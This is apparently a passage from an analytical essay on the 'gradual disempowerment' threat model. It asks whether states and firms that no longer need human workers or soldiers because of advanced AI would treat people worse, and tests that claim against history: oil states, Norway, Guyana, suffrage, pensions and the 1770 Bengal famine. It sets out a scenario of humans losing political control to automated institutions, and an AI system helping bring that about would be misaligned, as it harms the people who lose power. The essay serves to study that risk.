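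Protest might not make up for people's loss of political power. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise to protect jobs and human oversight, but then find that competition leaves them no workable way to do so. If 30% or 40% of people had no job, they would have far more time to organise and block roads. He thinks governments would respond by restricting civil liberties, especially since they would no longer need people to move about freely for work. Wiblin saw a tension in people losing political power just as they became more effective activists. Duvenaud agreed, and said that their effectiveness is what would provoke the crackdown.

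Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people will resist much earlier. He criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for describing feedback that speeds up the decline but none that slows it, so that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, so the prospect of advanced AI could cause major conflict before the technology arrives. If he is right, the timing matters a great deal, because the state in the example loses 40 if workers strike before AI takes over, but only 4 if they wait until AI does 90% of the work.

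## Have institutions treated people worse when they needed them less?

If institutions treat people tolerably because they need them, those that needed people less should have treated them worse. No state or company has ever run without people, but some have needed them less than others, so history provides a partial test of this prediction.

### States that live on oil

The main example in "Gradual Disempowerment" is the rentier state. Such a state gets much of its money from abroad, usually by selling oil, so it has less need to tax its own people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who pay little tax participate less in politics, and that the government can use the oil money to keep powerful families and the army loyal.

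In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested whether relying on oil makes states less democratic, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He compared each state's fuel exports, as a share of GDP, with its score five years later on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the most democratic. He adjusted for income, religion, membership of the OECD group of rich countries and how democratic the state already was. He estimated that a state as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points because of its oil. The estimate fell by about 40% when he also adjusted for other features of the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

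Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. This fits the dependence reply, because farming employs many more people than drilling and most of its income goes to private owners. However, when Ross compared each country only with its own past, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. That comparison matters more for AI, because the worry is about what happens to a country after it stops needing its people.

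Haber and Menaldo made the comparison over a much longer period, 1800 to 2006, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They found no systematic tendency for oil and other resources to hold back democracy. They concluded that 45 of the 53 countries that relied on resources had either benefited politically or seen no effect.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and argued that the link between oil and democracy depends on the period. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democracies more than twice as often as countries with it. Andersen and Ross think this changed because governments in developing countries took over their oil industries in the 1970s. Before that, a few large foreign companies had kept most of the profits.

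This timing fits the dependence reply well, since oil can't free a government from its taxpayers until the government gets the money. But the oil countries did become more democratic after the 1970s, though more slowly than the others. So much more of the evidence is about people who failed to gain rights than about people who lost them.

Ross gave three reasons why oil might hold back democracy. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, it can pay for stronger security forces, or the country can grow rich without the education and social change that often come before democracy. Only the first reason closely matches the argument about rentier states, and some scholars doubt it. Ross cites John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, who saw little evidence that taxation there had ever led people to demand a say in government. Heavy taxes had caused revolts, but the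 revolts had not turned into pressure for democracy.

Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018) test the tax explanation most directly, in *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*. They compiled better data on where governments get their money, and found that oil harms democracy mainly by changing the mix of government revenue, an effect that builds up over the long term. Dom (2018), in *Taxation and accountability in sub-Saharan Africa*, also found that governments that raise more tax are more accountable, mostly because of direct taxes such as income tax.

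Reviews of the whole field are less encouraging. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of 29 studies and found a meaningful negative link between oil and democracy, though its strength varied a lot by region and by a country's institutions. In the most recent book-length review, *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021), Smith and Waldner argue that the harm is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Latin American oil producers have become democratic since the early 1980s, while those in Southeast Asia have split between democracies and lasting dictatorships. Smith and Waldner also think the small Gulf monarchies distort the statistics, because researchers see only the states that survived. When they correct for this, they find no evidence that oil harms democracy.

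Oil probably helps some dictatorships last. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see substantial evidence for this, even though researchers still disagree about whether a general resource curse exists. There is much less agreement that oil undermines established democracies, although Prichard and colleagues report an anti-democratic effect there too.

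Less democracy doesn't always mean worse treatment, either. Citizens of Kuwait and Qatar pay no income tax, and their governments provide free healthcare and many comfortable public jobs. These citizens live well but have little say over the state, which looks like relative disempowerment. Rentier states like these are therefore poor evidence that people will go hungry once a state stops needing their taxes.

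The Gulf states are also an awkward case for the dependence reply. Foreigners do most of the work there and make up nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. These economies would stop without them, yet for decades the law tied foreign workers to their employers, and many worked in dangerous heat for low pay. Citizens, whose work the economy needs far less, live much better. A defender of the reply could answer that employers need migrant workers as a group but can easily replace any one of them, and can have troublemakers deported. This seems right, but it means being needed gives people little bargaining power unless they are also hard to replace.

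### Norway and Guyana

Norway was a democracy long before it had oil. Nearly all men could vote from 1898 and women from 1913, and companies found its first big oil field in 1969. By Ross's measure, Norway's economy later relied on oil exports slightly more than Iran's did, but he saw no discernible harm to democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. His model implies that oil does much less damage to democracy in countries that are already rich.

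In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll (2026) treat consolidated democracies such as Norway as immune to the political harm oil can cause. They report research suggesting that a country with good political institutions before it finds oil is very unlikely to suffer politically. This supports critics of "Gradual Disempowerment", since many rich democracies will already have their institutions in place when advanced AI arrives.

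But Norway never stopped needing its people. The government puts its oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad, and the fund pays for only about a quarter of the state budget. Taxes pay for most of the rest, and most adults work. Norwegian voters had enough power to decide what to do with the windfall, and their choice kept the state dependent on them. Voters elsewhere could try something similar with the profits from AI, but they would find it harder to keep the state dependent on their work if AI could do that work more cheaply.

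Guyana is a less clear example. ExxonMobil found oil off its coast in 2015, and oil now provides more than 37% of government revenue. The government that lost the 2020 election refused to leave office for five months. Swenson and Schmoll interviewed 11 politicians, diplomats and other experts, and concluded that oil was not the cause. They blame winner-take-all elections in an ethnically divided country, and parties that have never been very committed to democracy. The crisis also began before oil production was fully under way. Their account of 2020 is reasonable, but Guyana has had oil money for only a few years, and the effect that Prichard and colleagues describe is slow.

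### Why states extended schooling and the vote

Duvenaud argues that states have treated people better when they needed them more. He told 80,000 Hours that Western states have allowed freedom, private property and self-determination because this has been the best way to achieve growth. As Wiblin summarises his view, democracy owes more to rivalry between countries than to moral progress, because countries that schooled their people and gave them a say in government became richer and stronger in war.

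MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe develop the general theory in *Anarchy as Architect* (2024). They argue that competition between states pushes them towards whatever internal organisation makes them powerful, and that new technology can change which organisation that is. States will tend to educate and free people if an educated and fairly free population makes them strong, but the same competition could push them the other way if their strength comes from machines.

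The theory explains why a well-meaning government might not be able to protect people by itself, but it depends on fierce competition. Since 1945, states have very rarely disappeared through conquest, so a country that spends generously on people it doesn't need might fall behind its rivals and still survive.

Kulveit and colleagues cite work by Agustina Paglayan for the claim that states built schools because they depended on their citizens. In her study *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), Paglayan found that governments in Europe and Latin America tended to expand primary schooling after civil wars. In Chile, after the 1859 civil war, the central government built up schooling in the provinces that had rebelled. Paglayan argues that it did this to teach obedience rather than as a concession.

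This supports the claim only loosely. The governments she describes did depend on ordinary people not to rebel, but they valued schooling because it made people easier to rule. A state that could prevent rebellion with automated surveillance might see less point in schools, so her findings fit the fear about AI better than they fit Duvenaud's account of the past.

The evidence on voting is similar. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, studied extensions of the vote in Europe between 1820 and 1938. They used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure how much each government was likely to fear revolution at home. Governments were more likely to extend the vote when the threat was higher. Aidt and Jensen also found weaker evidence that war led to reform, and little support for other explanations.

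War is only a rough measure of a state's need for soldiers, and the evidence from individual countries is mixed. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after conscripting millions of them, and lowered the age to 19 for men who had served. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men of 18 to fight in Vietnam. But Prussia had conscription from 1814 and kept a voting system that heavily favoured the rich until 1918. Russia made nearly all men liable for military service in 1874 but had no elected national parliament until 1906.

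Duvenaud's claim that life "can only get so bad when you're needed" is harder to defend. He uses North Korea to show how little control people can have over a state. But North Korea has one of the world's largest armies and an economy that depends on human labour, so it needs its people as much as almost any state does. Yet hundreds of thousands of them, perhaps many more, died in the famine of the 1990s.

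Duvenaud is more convincing about why some states treated people well than about how badly states can treat people they need. In most of these cases, people gained when they were both useful and frightening to the government, and AI could make them less useful and less frightening.

### People whom the economy does not need

Rich countries spend heavily on people who will never work again. Public pensions alone cost OECD countries about 8% of GDP on average. If a state looks after people only because it needs their work, this spending is hard to explain.

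Dictatorships pay pensions too, so older people's votes can't be the only reason states pay them. *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin, 2004) compared 142 countries from 1960 to 1990 and found that democracies and non-democracies with similar incomes and populations spent similar amounts on pensions. Older people do vote more in the US, where 76% of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted in the 2020 presidential election, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24, according to the Census Bureau.

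Family ties probably do a lot to protect pensioners. Most workers have parents, and nearly all of them expect to grow old, so a government that cuts pensions annoys people whose work it does need. The law also helps, because people who have paid into a pension scheme for decades feel entitled to what it promised them. Legislatures can change the law, though, and many have raised the pension age.

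Nazi Germany is an extreme example of a state that treated some people as a burden. The regime used propaganda to tell Germans how much disabled people cost them, and between January 1940 and August 1941 doctors and officials killed more than 70,000 patients in gas chambers. Relatives and clergy protested. After Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, condemned the killings in a sermon in August 1941, Hitler ordered the gassing stopped, apparently because he worried about public morale during the war. Doctors and nurses kept killing patients less openly, by starvation and overdose.

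The patients had no bargaining power of their own. The limited protection they got came from families and churchgoers whose support the regime needed. Pensioners today are much safer, but they too rely partly on people who work. If nobody's work mattered, pensioners would have to rely on votes, the law and the affection of whoever was still in charge. Those may be enough, since the owners of an automated economy would have parents too, but no society has yet had to rely on them alone.

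### Bengal under the East India Company

Some institutions have also done enormous harm to people they needed. The English East India Company, a shareholder-owned business, won the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765. Most of the tax came from land, so the Company's income depended on the people who farmed it.

The rains failed in 1769, and famine followed in 1770. Warren Hastings, the Company's governor of Bengal, told its directors in 1772 that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, which would be about 10 million people. Some later historians put the toll at a little over a million.

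The Company lost little tax income. By Hastings's figures, it collected about 15.3 million rupees in the year before the drought, 13.1 million in 1769–70, and 14.0 million in the year of the famine. In 1771–72, with far fewer people left to pay, it collected slightly more than before the drought.

Hastings explained that officials had kept the revenue up by force. One method was najay, a charge that made the surviving residents of an area pay the rents of neighbours who had died or fled. The Victorian historian W. W. Hunter wrote that officials cut the land tax by less than 5% during the famine and then raised it by 10% for the following year.

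The dependence reply can be defended against this in two ways. First, the harm eventually hurt the Company too. In 1773, the Company was short of cash, partly because of its military spending and a banking crisis. It needed a £1.4 million loan from the British government, and Parliament began to supervise it more closely. In 1789, its governor-general, Lord Cornwallis, described a third of its land in Bengal as jungle inhabited only by wild beasts.

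The other answer is that the Company needed farmers in general more than it needed any particular farmer, and farmers could not easily organise. Its Indian soldiers had more power. When many of them rebelled in 1857, defeating them took a major war, and the British government took over the Company's territories the following year.

Both answers are fair, but they make the reply much less reassuring about the present. Kulveit and colleagues write that harmful systems have eventually collapsed when they failed to meet people's basic needs. But the Company governed Bengal for another 88 years after the famine, and a limit on harm this slow would be little comfort to the people living under the institution.

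The Bengal famine is even stronger evidence against the precedent version of the objection, which says that people have lived under institutions they did not control without catastrophe. At least a million people died while the East India Company, an actual corporation, went on collecting taxes. Humanity survived and Bengal's population later recovered, so a supporter of the objection can still say that such disasters are not permanent. But the Company was run by people whom Parliament could question and replace, and it relied on soldiers who could mutiny, whereas an automated institution might have neither constraint.

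### What rentier states still need people for

The richest oil states still need soldiers, police officers and clerks, so they show only what happens when a government needs its people somewhat less. Their behaviour during the Arab uprisings of 2011 suggests how much this remaining dependence matters. Saudi Arabia's citizens pay no income tax, but the government announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits, presumably because it still feared them.

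In Egypt, which has much less oil, the army declined to crush the protests, and President Hosni Mubarak lost power. Bahrain's rulers had long recruited many of their police from abroad. When protests spread there, about 1,000 Saudi troops came to support the rulers, and the monarchy survived. Foreign troops have fewer friends and relatives in the crowd, and automated forces would have none. If AI replaced soldiers as well as taxpayers, the effect on how states treat people could be considerably larger than any found in the studies of oil.

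The comparison with rentier states can also overstate the risk. Oil money reached most of those states before their people had won much say in government, whereas many people who will live with advanced AI already have votes, courts and trade unions. They could use these while their work still matters to keep some control. Norway is the nearest precedent, but Norwegians made their choices about oil while the country still needed their work.
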